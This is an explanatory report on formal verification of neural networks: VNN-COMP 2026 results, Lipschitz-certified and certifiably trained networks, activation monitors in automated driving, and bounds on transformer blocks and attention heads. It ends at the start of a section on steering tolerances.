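*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* compared 13 tools on 3,373 problems in its main track. α,β-CROWN came first, as it had in 2025, solving 3,164 problems (94%) with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second, with 3,108 problems solved and no wrong answers. Two researchers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. PyRAT and NeuralSAT came next, well behind.

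The table shows the percentage of problems that the top three tools solved on some benchmarks in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. A problem counts as solved if the tool gave a correct proof or a valid counterexample.

| Networks | Weights | Problems | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | 12 | 100 | 100 | 91.7 |
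| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Artificial networks with two inputs | 17,000–67 million | 32 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Photographs, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 80 | 79 | 59.5 |
| Photographs, 200 classes (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 200 | 88.5 | 89 | 55 |
| Large photographs (VGG16) | 138 million | 18 | 100 | 88.9 | 83.3 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 61.5 | 55.5 | 35 |

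Tools can now verify most small control networks. When researchers first posed the ACAS Xu problems, proofs took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. But a small network can still be hard for most tools. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 problems about the Lyapunov stability of a drone controller, while the next best tool solved 11%.

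The benchmark organisers removed CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and transformer images that simple linear bounds could already prove robust, as well as transformer images on which an attack succeeded. The percentages for the photograph classifiers and transformers therefore cover only the harder images, with 100 seconds allowed for each, and are not robustness rates.

More time doesn't always help. While preparing another benchmark, Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 problems about six image classifiers trained to be easy to verify. With a limit of 1,000 seconds, it left about 5% of the problems unsolved, and 14% for one of the networks.

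α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties for VGG16, most in under half a minute. This is a large advance on DLV, whose search through the same architecture gave no certificate. The properties cover changes ranging from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. However, a small enough change leaves few neurons undecided even in a very large network, so these proofs do not show that VGG16 is robust to changes of a useful size.

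The benefit of splitting also varies by benchmark. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, searches for a counterexample and then tries linear bounds without splitting. It found 120 proofs on malware classifiers, one fewer than α,β-CROWN, but only 54 on ACAS Xu, where α,β-CROWN found 139.

For the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, compared with 61.5% for α,β-CROWN. Some of ACT's proofs may be false. Other tools normally expose a false proof by finding a counterexample, but this benchmark excludes images with known counterexamples, and its creators warn that it may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. The transformers had only two or three layers and classified about 60% of ordinary images correctly.

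### Wrong answers and near misses

Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. Agate did so 955 times, partly because a late bug corrupted its counterexamples. NeuralSAT did so 94 times, 86 of them on a benchmark of sentence classifiers. It solved 89% of the problems in that benchmark, but the penalties reduced its score there to zero. α,β-CROWN gave one wrong answer, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples that ordinary attacks tend to miss.

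Judging such disagreements is hard because different hardware can round numbers differently. In 2025 the organisers noticed that a counterexample could violate a property on one machine but not on another. Kaulen and colleagues therefore published two sets of results, one that required an exact violation and one that allowed a tolerance of 0.000001. The tools' answers were the same in both, but the tolerance raised the number of wrong answers from 2 to 20 for CORA and from 55 to 437 for SobolBox, because more counterexamples counted as valid and contradicted more proofs.

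The running example shows how a tolerance can make two contradictory answers both correct. With a radius of 0.62499, the lowest possible margin is 0.00002, so a tool that proves robustness is right. But if the judges accept inputs up to 0.0001 outside the region, another tool can report the point (1, −0.62505) as a counterexample, since the margin there is −0.0001 and the network chooses class B. The second tool has refuted robustness over a slightly larger region than the one the first tool verified.

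Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample's input must lie exactly within the stated region. The judges then run the network on it with a fixed version of the software. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is correct and any tool that claimed a proof loses points. If the output misses a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still earns full points, but the counterexample can't be used to penalize a tool that claimed a proof.

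Two contradictory answers can thus still both earn points in borderline cases, but a near miss no longer counts against a correct proof. The rule makes the judging repeatable, but the reference run is also rounded, so it can't establish what exact arithmetic would give. In the longer term, the organisers aim to require tools to submit proofs that others can check.

### How far this is from large language models

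The largest network in the 2026 competition, VGG16, has 138 million weights. Kimi K2, a language model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has about one trillion, roughly 7,000 times as many. The leading American companies do not publish the sizes of their current models.

The comparison with VGG16 makes verifiers look closer to handling language models than they are, because VGG16 is a convolutional network and language models are transformers. The transformers in the photograph benchmark had at most 76,000 weights, and Kimi K2 has about 13 million times as many. α,β-CROWN still left more than a third of the selected problems unsolved, even for changes of one grey level per pixel. Other benchmarks included larger networks with transformer layers, but these had only four or five inputs.

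## Can a network be built or trained so that its robustness is easy to prove?

Designers can make a network's robustness easier to prove by building it from layers that cannot magnify a change in their input, or by training it with the same kind of bounds that a verifier computes. The first approach has produced certificates for a network with two billion weights, about 14 times as many as VGG16. Both approaches reduce accuracy on unaltered inputs.

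### Certificates from Lipschitz constants

If the margin has Lipschitz constant K, an input change of size r lowers it by at most K·r, so the decision stays the same for every change smaller than the margin divided by K.

The hard part is finding K. Multiplying the layers' own constants gives a simple upper bound. If one layer magnifies changes by at most 2 and the next by at most 3, the two together magnify them by at most 6.

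In the running example, the hidden layer has an L-infinity constant of 2, as shown earlier. The margin, h1 − h2 + 1.25, moves by at most twice the larger change in h1 and h2, so the output step also has constant 2. Multiplying the two constants gives 4, so the certified radius is 1.25/4 = 0.3125. The margin's true constant is 2, which gives the exact radius, 1.25/2 = 0.625.

The product is too large because no single input change is the worst case for both layers. To move x1 + x2 or x1 − x2 by 2r, a change must move both inputs by r, which leaves the other expression unchanged. But the output step doubles a change only if h1 and h2 move equally far in opposite directions. Interval bounds gave the same radius for a similar reason.

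This error compounds with depth. Ten of the sum-and-difference layers described earlier together magnify L-infinity distances by 32, but the product of their constants is 2 to the power 10, or 1,024.

Ordinary training produces a network whose true Lipschitz constant is unknown. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) call the product bound overly pessimistic for such networks in *Lipschitz Thinking*, their review of ten years of work on the subject. Without a known constant, a large margin does not show that a decision is robust. In their example, an ordinary network classified a small photograph with a margin of 10.2, but changing the photograph by an L2 distance of about 0.07 was enough to reduce the margin to zero. A network built to have constant 1 had a certified radius of 0.24 on a photograph from the same dataset.

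### Layers that cannot magnify a change

The product bound can be exact under a different distance, such as L2, where a sum-and-difference layer magnifies every change by √2. Ten such layers magnify changes by a factor of 32, which is also the product of their constants. In the running example, both steps have an L2 constant of √2, so the product is 2 and the certified radius equals the true radius of 0.625.

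Dividing the weights of a sum-and-difference layer by √2 makes them an orthogonal matrix. A layer with orthogonal weights rotates or reflects its input and may add constants, so it preserves L2 distances. A chain of such layers therefore has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and inserting ReLUs cannot raise it.

When the list of scores has Lipschitz constant 1, the margin can change by up to √2 times the input change, because one score can fall while another rises. The certified radius is therefore the margin divided by √2. One run of the network gives both the decision and its certificate, so no external verifier is needed. Since the constant holds for every input, the network can also certify its decisions on new inputs after deployment.

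With ReLU, the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants can be a loose bound even in L2. For example, a network can compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Its two linear layers each have a constant of √2, so the product is 2, although |x| never magnifies a change. Many designs replace ReLU with functions that sort values in pairs or take the absolute value of some of them.

Ordinary training steps would not keep the weights orthogonal. Adding a penalty for departures from orthogonality is simple, but it leaves the weights only approximately orthogonal, so the constant may exceed 1. Most designs compute the weights from unrestricted numbers, using a formula that always gives a layer whose constant is 1. For example, a layer with two inputs could rotate them by an angle that training adjusts. A newer approach changes the training step so that each update leads from one orthogonal matrix to another.

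Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) used this last approach in *LipNeXt* to build the network with two billion weights. They also had to replace convolutions, the layers that combine neighbouring pixels in most image networks. They proved that a convolution on a single channel, with edges that wrap around, preserves all distances only if it just shifts the image and possibly reverses the sign of its values. LipNeXt therefore shifts some of its values by one pixel between orthogonal layers. Without the shifts, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%.

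The software library *Orthogonium* (2025) runs orthogonal layers only about 10% slower than ordinary convolutions on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Attention is a bigger obstacle to provable robustness because it multiplies activations by one another, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs. Researchers have designed modified versions that do have one, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

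### How much accuracy the guarantee costs

A network with Lipschitz constant 1 is useful only if its margins are large, so training has to penalise small margins. For example, to certify a radius ε, the loss can penalise every training image whose margin is below √2·ε.

The usual measure of success is certified accuracy, another name for the verified accuracy defined earlier. The table gives LipNeXt's results in percent. The radii are L2 distances, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

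| Dataset | Weights | Extra generated training images | Accuracy | Certified at 0.14 | Certified at 0.28 | Certified at 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 256 million | no | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 million | yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 512 million | yes | 63.6 | 55.2 | 39.2 | 28.3 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 256 million | no | 45.5 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 18.0 |
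| ImageNet | 2 billion | no | 57.0 | 41.2 | – | – |

These radii are small. A change of 0.14 can move one colour value of one pixel by 36 of its 255 levels, or all 3,072 values of a CIFAR image by about two-thirds of a level each.

For comparison, a seven-layer network trained in the ordinary way reached 91.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024). LipNeXt needed many more weights and extra images to exceed that. The loss of accuracy is much larger on ImageNet, where ordinary classifiers have exceeded 80% for years.

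Accuracy also falls as the target radius grows. When Hu and colleagues trained a two-billion-weight network on ImageNet for a radius of 1, its accuracy was only 41.0% and its certified accuracy was 22.4%. On CIFAR-10 without extra images, an older design called AOL still has a higher certified accuracy (49.0%) than LipNeXt at a radius of 0.42, but it classifies only 71.6% of unaltered images correctly.

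More training data helps, but with diminishing returns. Brau and colleagues cite a finding that doubling the training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. All these certificates assume exact arithmetic, and *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) shows that rounding can make them false.

### Training on the worst case

Orthogonal layers are much more useful for certifying robustness to L2 perturbations than to L-infinity perturbations. On a CIFAR image, an L2 certificate of radius 0.14 guarantees robustness to L-infinity perturbations of only two-thirds of a grey level. To certify robustness to larger L-infinity perturbations, researchers usually train ordinary ReLU networks to be easier for a verifier to analyse.

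Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that is high when the network gives the true class a low probability. With two classes, the usual loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin of the true class. In the running example with L-infinity changes of up to 0.4, and with A as the true class, there are three margins one could use:

| Margin used | Value | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| At the reference input | 1.25 | 0.25 |
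| True minimum over the region | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Interval lower bound | −0.35 | 0.88 |

Ordinary training reduces the loss on the training inputs. A robust network needs a low worst-case loss, which is the highest loss that any allowed perturbation of an input can cause, but computing this exactly is as hard as verification. Adversarial training estimates it by running an attack and using the loss at the worst input found, which may be too low. Certified training propagates bounds through the network at every training step and uses the resulting upper bound on the loss, which is never too low but may be much too high.

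Adversarial training produces networks that resist attacks but are hard to certify. Mao, Balauca and Vechev tested one such network on CIFAR-10 with L-infinity changes of up to 2/255. It correctly classified 72.4% of images under a strong attack, but a verifier given 1,000 seconds per image could not certify any of the first ten, so the researchers estimated its certified accuracy at about zero.

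Certified training favours weights for which the bounds are tight. Suppose we replace the hidden layer of the running example with h1 = ReLU(1 + x2) and h2 = ReLU(1 − x2). Near (1, 0) the margin is still 1.25 + 2·x2, so the decisions there are the same. But each hidden value now moves by at most ε, so the interval bound is 1.25 − 2ε, which certifies the exact radius of 0.625. For changes of up to 0.4, the interval loss falls from 0.88 to 0.49.

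### Why looser bounds can train better

In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) found that training with tighter bounds produced worse networks, even though tighter bounds overestimate the worst case less. They trained the same MNIST network with several kinds of bounds for L-infinity changes of up to 0.3. Certified accuracy was 86.8% with the looser interval bounds, compared with 70.2% for the linear bounds of CROWN and 69.8% for zonotopes.

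They also proved that if training always found the best possible weights, a bound that is tighter on every network could never do worse than a looser one. One bound they tested is always at least as tight as intervals but reached only 83.7%, so training must have failed to find the best weights.

Training follows the slope of the loss, which is misleading if the loss jumps. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (Balauca, Müller and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the network ReLU(x + w) + 1, where x ranges from −1 to 1 and w is the number being trained. For w between −1 and 1, the lowest output is always 1, and interval bounds give exactly that value. The common rule for linear bounds uses a lower line with slope 0 when w is zero or negative and slope 1 when w is positive. The resulting bound is 1 up to w = 0, drops almost to 0 just above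 that point, and then rises gradually with w. At w = 0.1, following the slope to raise the bound therefore means increasing w, even though reducing w to 0 would raise the bound from 0.1 to 1.

Balauca and colleagues removed such jumps by averaging the loss over small random changes to the weights. In one comparison, this raised certified accuracy with linear bounds from 90.0% to 91.9%. Intervals did best without the averaging, at 91.2%. The gain over intervals is small, but the reversal in ranking is good evidence that jumps and other irregularities in the loss caused the paradox.

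The leading methods still use intervals but combine them with attacks. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the attack loss and the interval loss. In the running example, equal weights would give a loss of about 0.69. SABR propagates intervals only from a small box around the worst input that an attack finds. Neither loss is a valid upper bound on the worst case, but the certificates are still sound because a verifier checks the trained network separately.

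### What a fair comparison found

Each of these methods has settings that trade accuracy for certified accuracy, and papers usually report results for only one choice of settings. A new method can then appear better because its creators tuned it more carefully. Mao, Balauca and Vechev tuned all methods systematically and found that recent ones had a considerably smaller advantage, but they still compared only one choice of settings per method.

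Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, compared the whole range of trade-offs instead. For each method and test, an automated search tried 300 combinations of settings. The table gives accuracy followed by certified accuracy, in percent. For each method, it shows the result with the highest certified accuracy among those the paper lists. All results are for the same seven-layer design. CROWN-IBP uses intervals for the hidden layers and linear bounds for the output.

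| Training method | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 2/255 | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, L-infinity 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 69.2 / 56.0 | 51.0 / 35.4 | 32.1 / 21.6 |
| CROWN-IBP | 76.3 / 60.9 | 52.5 / 34.4 | 30.8 / 22.2 |
| SABR | 80.2 / 64.4 | 54.9 / 35.0 | 40.6 / 28.9 |
| MTL-IBP | 79.9 / 64.5 | 54.2 / 35.3 | 39.8 / 30.7 |

Earlier papers had under-tuned the older methods. With better tuning, CROWN-IBP gained more than five percentage points in both accuracy and certified accuracy at 2/255 over its published result. The newer methods are still clearly better at the two smaller radii. At 8/255, however, certified accuracy has hardly improved since interval training appeared in 2018, and every method loses more than a third of the 91.3% accuracy that ordinary training achieves.

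Even these figures are too optimistic, because Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos chose settings by their results on the test images, a common practice in the field, to allow comparison with earlier work. When they chose settings on separate images instead, every method performed worse at 2/255. They concluded that earlier papers had substantially overestimated performance.

Proofs for these networks also remain slow to compute. Verifying the MTL-IBP networks at 2/255 took 1,311 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. A limit of 100 seconds cut this to 208 hours without changing which settings gave the best trade-offs.

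Two newer methods train a network partly to imitate an adversarially trained "teacher", which is more accurate but hard to certify. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) trains the network to match the teacher's activations in the last hidden layer. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) trains it to match the teacher's class probabilities instead, which raised certified accuracy by up to 5.4 percentage points over matching activations. Both papers report improvements over earlier methods, but the re-evaluation included neither new method, so it is unclear how much of the gain would remain if all the methods were tuned equally.

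### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing certifies an averaged version of a network instead of the network itself. It adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs the network on each, and returns the class that gets the most votes. The vote shares change only gradually as the input changes, and Brau and colleagues show that this is a Lipschitz guarantee whose constant depends only on the amount of noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25 and the winning class would get at least 90% of the votes, the certified L2 radius is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32, where 1.28 is the point below which 90% of a standard bell curve lies. The method works for networks of any size and design because it uses only their decisions. But nobody can compute the exact vote shares, so the method estimates them from a sample, and each certificate has a stated probability of being wrong. *Auditing Adversarial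 Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) uses a typical set-up, with 10,000 noisy copies per image and an error probability of 0.001. Hu and colleagues consider that error probability too high for security-critical uses, and reducing it requires more copies. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can be certified with a single run and no sampling error.

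## Can a proof begin at a hidden layer?

A proof can begin at a hidden layer if the verifier has a set that contains every relevant activation at that layer. The verifier then needs to analyse only the later layers. The hard part is showing that the set is large enough and that it matches the situations the proof is supposed to cover.

The robustness proofs described so far start from a region around a given input, but many safety requirements concern what an image shows, such as "if the road bends sharply right, never suggest steering sharply left". Nobody can write "the road bends right" as a constraint on pixel values. Allowing every pixel to take any value doesn't help, because the verifier then finds counterexamples that no camera on a real road would record, such as images without texture.

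### Reading the property from a late layer

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, proposed a way around this for networks that turn a camera image directly into driving information, such as the next point the car should head for. People label training images according to whether the road bends right. A small classifier then learns to predict these labels from the activation of a late layer. The verifier searches for an activation at that layer for which the classifier predicts a right bend and the remaining layers produce a forbidden output.

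The method assumes that the classifier is right about every possible image. Under that assumption, two lemmas connect the search to the images:

- **Lemma 1.** Suppose no list of numbers at the late layer makes the classifier answer "yes" and also leads to a forbidden output. Then the network is safe for every image that has the property.
- **Lemma 2.** The same conclusion holds if the verifier searches only a set that contains the activation of every possible input.

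Lemma 1 holds because every image produces some list of numbers at the late layer. Lemma 2 lets the verifier ignore activations that no input can produce. Bound propagation can supply the required set of activations.

In the running example, let the property be "x2 is not negative", and let the classifier output "yes" when h1 ≥ h2. The classifier outputs "yes" whenever the property holds, because x1 + x2 ≥ x1 − x2 when x2 is not negative, and ReLU preserves that order. Every pair (h1, h2) with h1 ≥ h2 has a margin of at least 1.25. Lemma 1 therefore proves that the network chooses class A whenever x2 is not negative, and the verifier does not have to analyse the first layer. The classifier also outputs "yes" for some inputs with a negative x2, such as (−2, −1), where both hidden values are zero. False positives like this only add cases for the verifier to check.

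As an example of Lemma 2, suppose both inputs lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and we want to prove that every such pair gets class A. Lemma 1 can't prove this, since the hidden values (0, 2) lead to class B. But interval bounds show that both hidden values lie between 0 and 1, where the margin is at least 0.25.

### Assuming the range seen in training

A set that provably contains every activation may be too loose to prove anything about a large network. Cheng and colleagues instead recorded the lowest and highest value of each late-layer neuron over the training images and restricted the verifier to those ranges. A new image can produce a value outside them, so a car using the network has to check these neurons while driving and raise a warning when one leaves its range. The proof applies only while there is no warning.

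Suppose the training inputs of the running example gave hidden values between 0.4 and 1.6. As calculated earlier, the margin in that box is at least 0.05, so the network always chooses class A there. The input (1, −0.65), for which the network chooses class B, produces hidden values of 0.35 and 1.65. Both are out of range, so the monitor would issue a warning.

Separate ranges for each neuron were often too loose, so Cheng and colleagues sometimes also had to record the smallest and largest difference between neighbouring neurons. In the running example, the box from 0 to 2.2 failed earlier because it contains the point (0, 2.2). If h2 never exceeded h1 by more than 1.2 in training, adding that limit raises the lowest margin to 0.05. The limit comes from training data, so the monitor has to check it too.

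### What the Audi network satisfied

Cheng and colleagues tried the method on a network that Audi developed as a standby system, which computes the car's next waypoint and its orientation there from a camera image. The data came from one stretch of the German A9 motorway, in varying weather and from different lanes. The verifier proved that, within the training ranges, the network never suggests steering far left when the road bends right. It could not prove that the network never suggests steering straight ahead in such a bend. The researchers suspected that the network itself was the main reason, but they did not report an image on which it made this mistake.

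For other properties, the method failed before the proof could start. A classifier trained on the late layers to detect traffic in adjacent lanes did little better than chance. The researchers attribute this to a network trained to output a waypoint discarding information it doesn't need for that purpose. In the running example, both hidden values are zero for (−2, 1) and for (−2, −1), so no classifier that uses only the hidden layer can tell whether x2 is positive. An earlier layer might still contain the information, but starting there would give the verifier more layers to analyse.

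### What happens when the classifier is wrong

A classifier that is right on every training image can still be wrong on new ones. Cheng and colleagues use γ for the probability that an image shows a right-hand bend but the classifier outputs "no". The proof doesn't cover such images, so they describe the result as a statistical guarantee with probability 1 − γ.

That figure can be misleadingly high when the property is rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 images show a right-hand bend and the classifier misses 10 of them. Then γ is 1% and the guarantee is 99%, but the proof leaves out a fifth of the bends. The share of bends missed is more useful. Both numbers are estimates from sampled images and may not hold for a different road or camera.

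A more serious problem is that the classifier and the waypoint output depend on the same earlier layers. If those layers produce the same activation for an unusual picture of a right-hand bend as for an ordinary left-hand bend, the classifier outputs "no" and the network's output is to steer left. The monitor doesn't warn, because the activation is normal. The proof remains valid, because it establishes only that the late layers never combine "bends right" with "steer far left".

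*Towards Robust Direct Perception Networks for Automated Driving* (Cheng, 2019) avoids the property classifier by starting from training images with known correct outputs. The method lets each value at a late layer change by up to κ, bounds the resulting output with intervals, and trains the network to keep that output within a tolerance of the correct one. If the training loss reaches zero, any new image whose values at that layer are each within κ of a training image's values gets an output within the tolerance of that training image's correct output. In the experiment, the network located the centre of the car's lane, with a tolerance of 10 pixels.

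In practice the loss never got close to zero, so the full guarantee did not apply. In attacks on six networks, the extra training made some much harder to fool and had little effect on others. Cheng also acknowledges that the guarantee does not cover road scenes far from the training data.

### How often activation monitors give false alarms

A conditional proof is of little use if the monitor warns too often, because the car then spends much of its time outside the proof's conditions. Activation monitoring is slightly older than the proofs that rely on it. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, recorded which neurons were on or off for each training input. Their monitor warned if a new input's pattern differed from every recorded pattern in more than a chosen number of neurons.

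In *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng (2020) considers a false alarm rate of 1% too high for automated driving. To reduce it, Cheng uses interval bounds to calculate how far small changes to each training image could move the monitored values, then widens the accepted ranges to include those movements. No image within the allowed distance of a training image can then trigger a warning.

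On a laboratory race track, this cut false alarms from 0.62% to 0.125% of images. The monitor detected darkness, construction sites and ice on the track about as often as before. At ten images per second, 0.125% still means a false alarm every 80 seconds on average. Widening the ranges further would make the safety property harder to prove, because the verifier has to cover every activation the monitor accepts. Cheng also found that some monitors with no false alarms hardly ever gave warnings.

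A newer test on a different task had worse results. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors on a network that locates runways in simulated images of aircraft landings. The network made errors on 20% of 2,212 test images. A monitor that checked ranges in the last layer before the output caught about a fifth of these errors and wrongly rejected 6.6% of all images. Adding monitors for the aircraft's position and for simple image properties, such as brightness, raised the share of errors caught to about half, but it also raised the share of images wrongly rejected to 31%. Dario and colleagues conclude that the system would be available too rarely for safety-critical use.

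They also added heavy noise to the images, which raised the network's error rate to 82%. The range monitor detected only about 6% of those errors, so an activation within the usual ranges is weak evidence that the network's output is correct. This doesn't undermine a conditional proof, which depends on the monitor detecting values outside the assumed ranges, not errors.

One reason is that a single box can include combinations of values that never occurred in training. If half the training activations in the running example were near (0, 0) and the other half near (2, 2), one box around all of them would also contain (0, 2), which leads to class B. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) therefore groups similar activations and gives each group its own box. *LoRA-BAM* (2025) does the same for fine-tuned language models and enlarges the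 boxes so that a reworded question is less likely to trigger a false alarm. Choosing the layer is still largely a matter of judgement, since the methods described in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) do not specify which one to monitor.

### Reusing a proof after an alarm

If a warning comes from an ordinary situation that the training data missed, engineers can enlarge the verified region to include it. Cheng and Yan (2020), in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, show that this doesn't always require a whole new proof. If the network maps every input in the enlarged region into the set that the old proof used at some layer, the part of the proof after that layer remains valid.

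In their example, the old proof allows a neuron in the second layer to range from 0 to 12. After both inputs' upper limits rise from 1 to 1.1, interval bounds give a maximum of 12.4, which exceeds the old proof's limit. An exact calculation for the first two layers alone gives a maximum of 6.2, so the old proof still applies.

The same idea works after small changes to the weights, as long as each updated layer still maps the old set at its input into the old set at its output. Computers can check the layers in parallel because no check depends on another's result. For a network that steered a one-tenth-scale car, re-proving a property took as little as 0.16% of the original time.

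### How errors add up across blocks

Guarantees about sets can be chained without loss if each part of the network maps its set into the next part's set. Guarantees of the form "this part of the network is accurate to within 0.01" are harder to combine, because later layers can magnify an earlier error.

Suppose we divide a network into n blocks and replace each with an approximation. Let e_i be the largest error that the approximation of block i makes when both versions get the same input, and let L_i be a Lipschitz constant for both versions of the block. If the two networks' activations differ by d before block i, they differ by at most L_i·d + e_i after it. Repeating this step for every block gives

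total error ≤ e_1·L_2·L_3·…·L_n + e_2·L_3·…·L_n + … + e_n.

If each block has an error of 0.01 and a Lipschitz constant of 2, the bound is 0.01 after one block, 0.03 after two and 0.07 after three. After thirty blocks, it is about 10.7 million. If all the constants were 1, as in the orthogonal networks of the previous section, the bound after thirty blocks would be only 0.3. As with other products of Lipschitz constants, the actual error may be far below the bound.

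### BlockCert

*BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) applied this formula to transformer language models. It makes a copy of each block, runs the original and the copy on a set of prompts, and records the differences in a file that others can check by repeating the run. Andric calls these files certificates, but they contain measurements on those prompts and are not proofs about other inputs.

The formula itself is proved, and Andric checked the proof in Lean. For TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights and 22 blocks, the errors used in the formula came from ten test prompts totaling 251 tokens (words or pieces of words). In five selected blocks, the largest errors ranged from 0.002 to 0.041. When Andric replaced the blocks with their copies, the largest difference anywhere in the model was 2.13, and on average the model predicted the test text almost exactly as well as before.

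This test is less demanding than it may appear, because the copies used the original weights. The differences came only from small numerical discrepancies between two programs meant to do the same calculation. The experiment did not test whether the method can verify a simplified version of a block.

The Lipschitz constants are too large for the formula to be useful here. Andric used a verifier to bound part of each selected block for changes of up to 1 in L2, and combined the results with a separate bound for attention. The resulting constants ranged from about 160,000 to 600,000 per block. Even if all 21 later blocks had a constant of only 100,000, the formula would multiply an error in the first block by 10^105. Andric also assumes that valid constants exist for whole blocks, because nobody has proved any that hold for all inputs.

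Measured growth was far slower. In another experiment, Andric weakened part of block 15 to make the model refuse more harmful requests. This changed that block's output by up to 4.26 and the model's final activation by up to 42.23. The maximum change therefore grew roughly tenfold over six blocks, or about 1.5 times per block. Other prompts might produce faster growth, so the measured rate can't replace a proved constant.

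### Certified attention patterns

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, use bounds to check claims about what happens inside a transformer. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what the individual parts of a network compute. One of its findings was that two attention heads in the first layer of the language model GPT-2 seemed to link the second occurrence of a name in a sentence to the first. (A head is one of several units in a layer that each calculate their own attention weights.) Such findings usually come from running the model on particular sentences. Zhang and colleagues asked whether a head would still give the most attention to the same token if the numbers representing the sentence changed slightly.

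For the first layer, the method can prove that an attention head's top choice stays the same when the input changes within a given range. A head gives each token a score, and the token with the highest score gets the most attention. In some transformers, the difference between two scores is exactly a quadratic function of the input changes, so adding up the largest possible value of each term gives a valid bound. GPT-2 rescales its inputs first, which adds another term that the method also bounds. If the bounds show that every other token's score stays below the leading token's, the head's choice is certified.

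For changes of up to 0.0005 in L-infinity norm, the method certified one of the two heads' choices on all 60 sentences with a repeated name, but the other's on only one. The second head was also less consistent on the unaltered sentences, behaving as described in 36 of 60.

For deeper layers and for the model's output, the method approximates the earlier layers with a linear formula and adds an allowance for the approximation error. Zhang and colleagues estimate this allowance from 30 sampled points and multiply it by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. The true error between the samples could be larger than this allowance, so the results are not proofs. The table compares the share of cases certified with the share in which an attack found no change.

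| What had to stay the same | Largest change | Certified (%) | Survived attack (%) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top token of GPT-2 heads, first layer | 0.001 | 70.2 | 72.7 | proof |
| Top token of GPT-2 heads, second layer | 0.001 | 47.9 | 78.1 | sampled allowance |
| Next token predicted by GPT-2 | 0.001 | 92 | 96 | sampled allowance |
| Next token predicted by GPT-2 | 0.002 | 40 | 90 | sampled allowance |
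| Top token of heads in a tiny transformer, fourth layer | 0.005 | 85 | 80 | sampled allowance |

In the last row, the method certified more cases than survived the attack, which a sound method can't do. Both percentages refer to the same 40 cases, so at least two of the certificates must be false. For GPT-2's next token, the researchers themselves found two certified cases that an attack could change when the safety factor was 1.5. They raised the factor to 2, and the attack then changed none of the certified cases. But they chose the new factor using the same cases, so this is not independent evidence that 2 is enough.

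A sound allowance must be at least as large as the true error. Zhang and colleagues argue that the method remains sound because a fully proved allowance exists and is always larger than the sampled one, but that doesn't show that the sampled one is large enough. In their test on the tiny transformer, the proved allowance was between 75 and about 2,000 times the sampled one, and using it would probably leave few deep-layer certificates.

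The certified changes are also too small to represent a different word. Changes of 0.001 to 0.002 are 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest replacement token. Even a full proof of these results would therefore not show that GPT-2's prediction stays the same when a synonym replaces a word.

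## Does a bound on the steering output keep a car in its lane?

A bound on the steering output limits how far a disturbance can move the steering at particular camera views. It does not by itself keep a car in its lane, because the car's path also depends on how long an error lasts, where the car already is and what the camera records next. A 2026 simulator study tried to connect the bound to lane keeping by calculating how large a steering error a car can tolerate. No certified car left its lane in the tests, but the study's criterion could also certify a network that steers off the road at one view and is steady everywhere else.

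### Why steering needs a tolerance

A steering angle of 3.1 degrees is usually as safe as one of 3.0, so the property to prove for steering is standard robustness, with δ as the tolerance.

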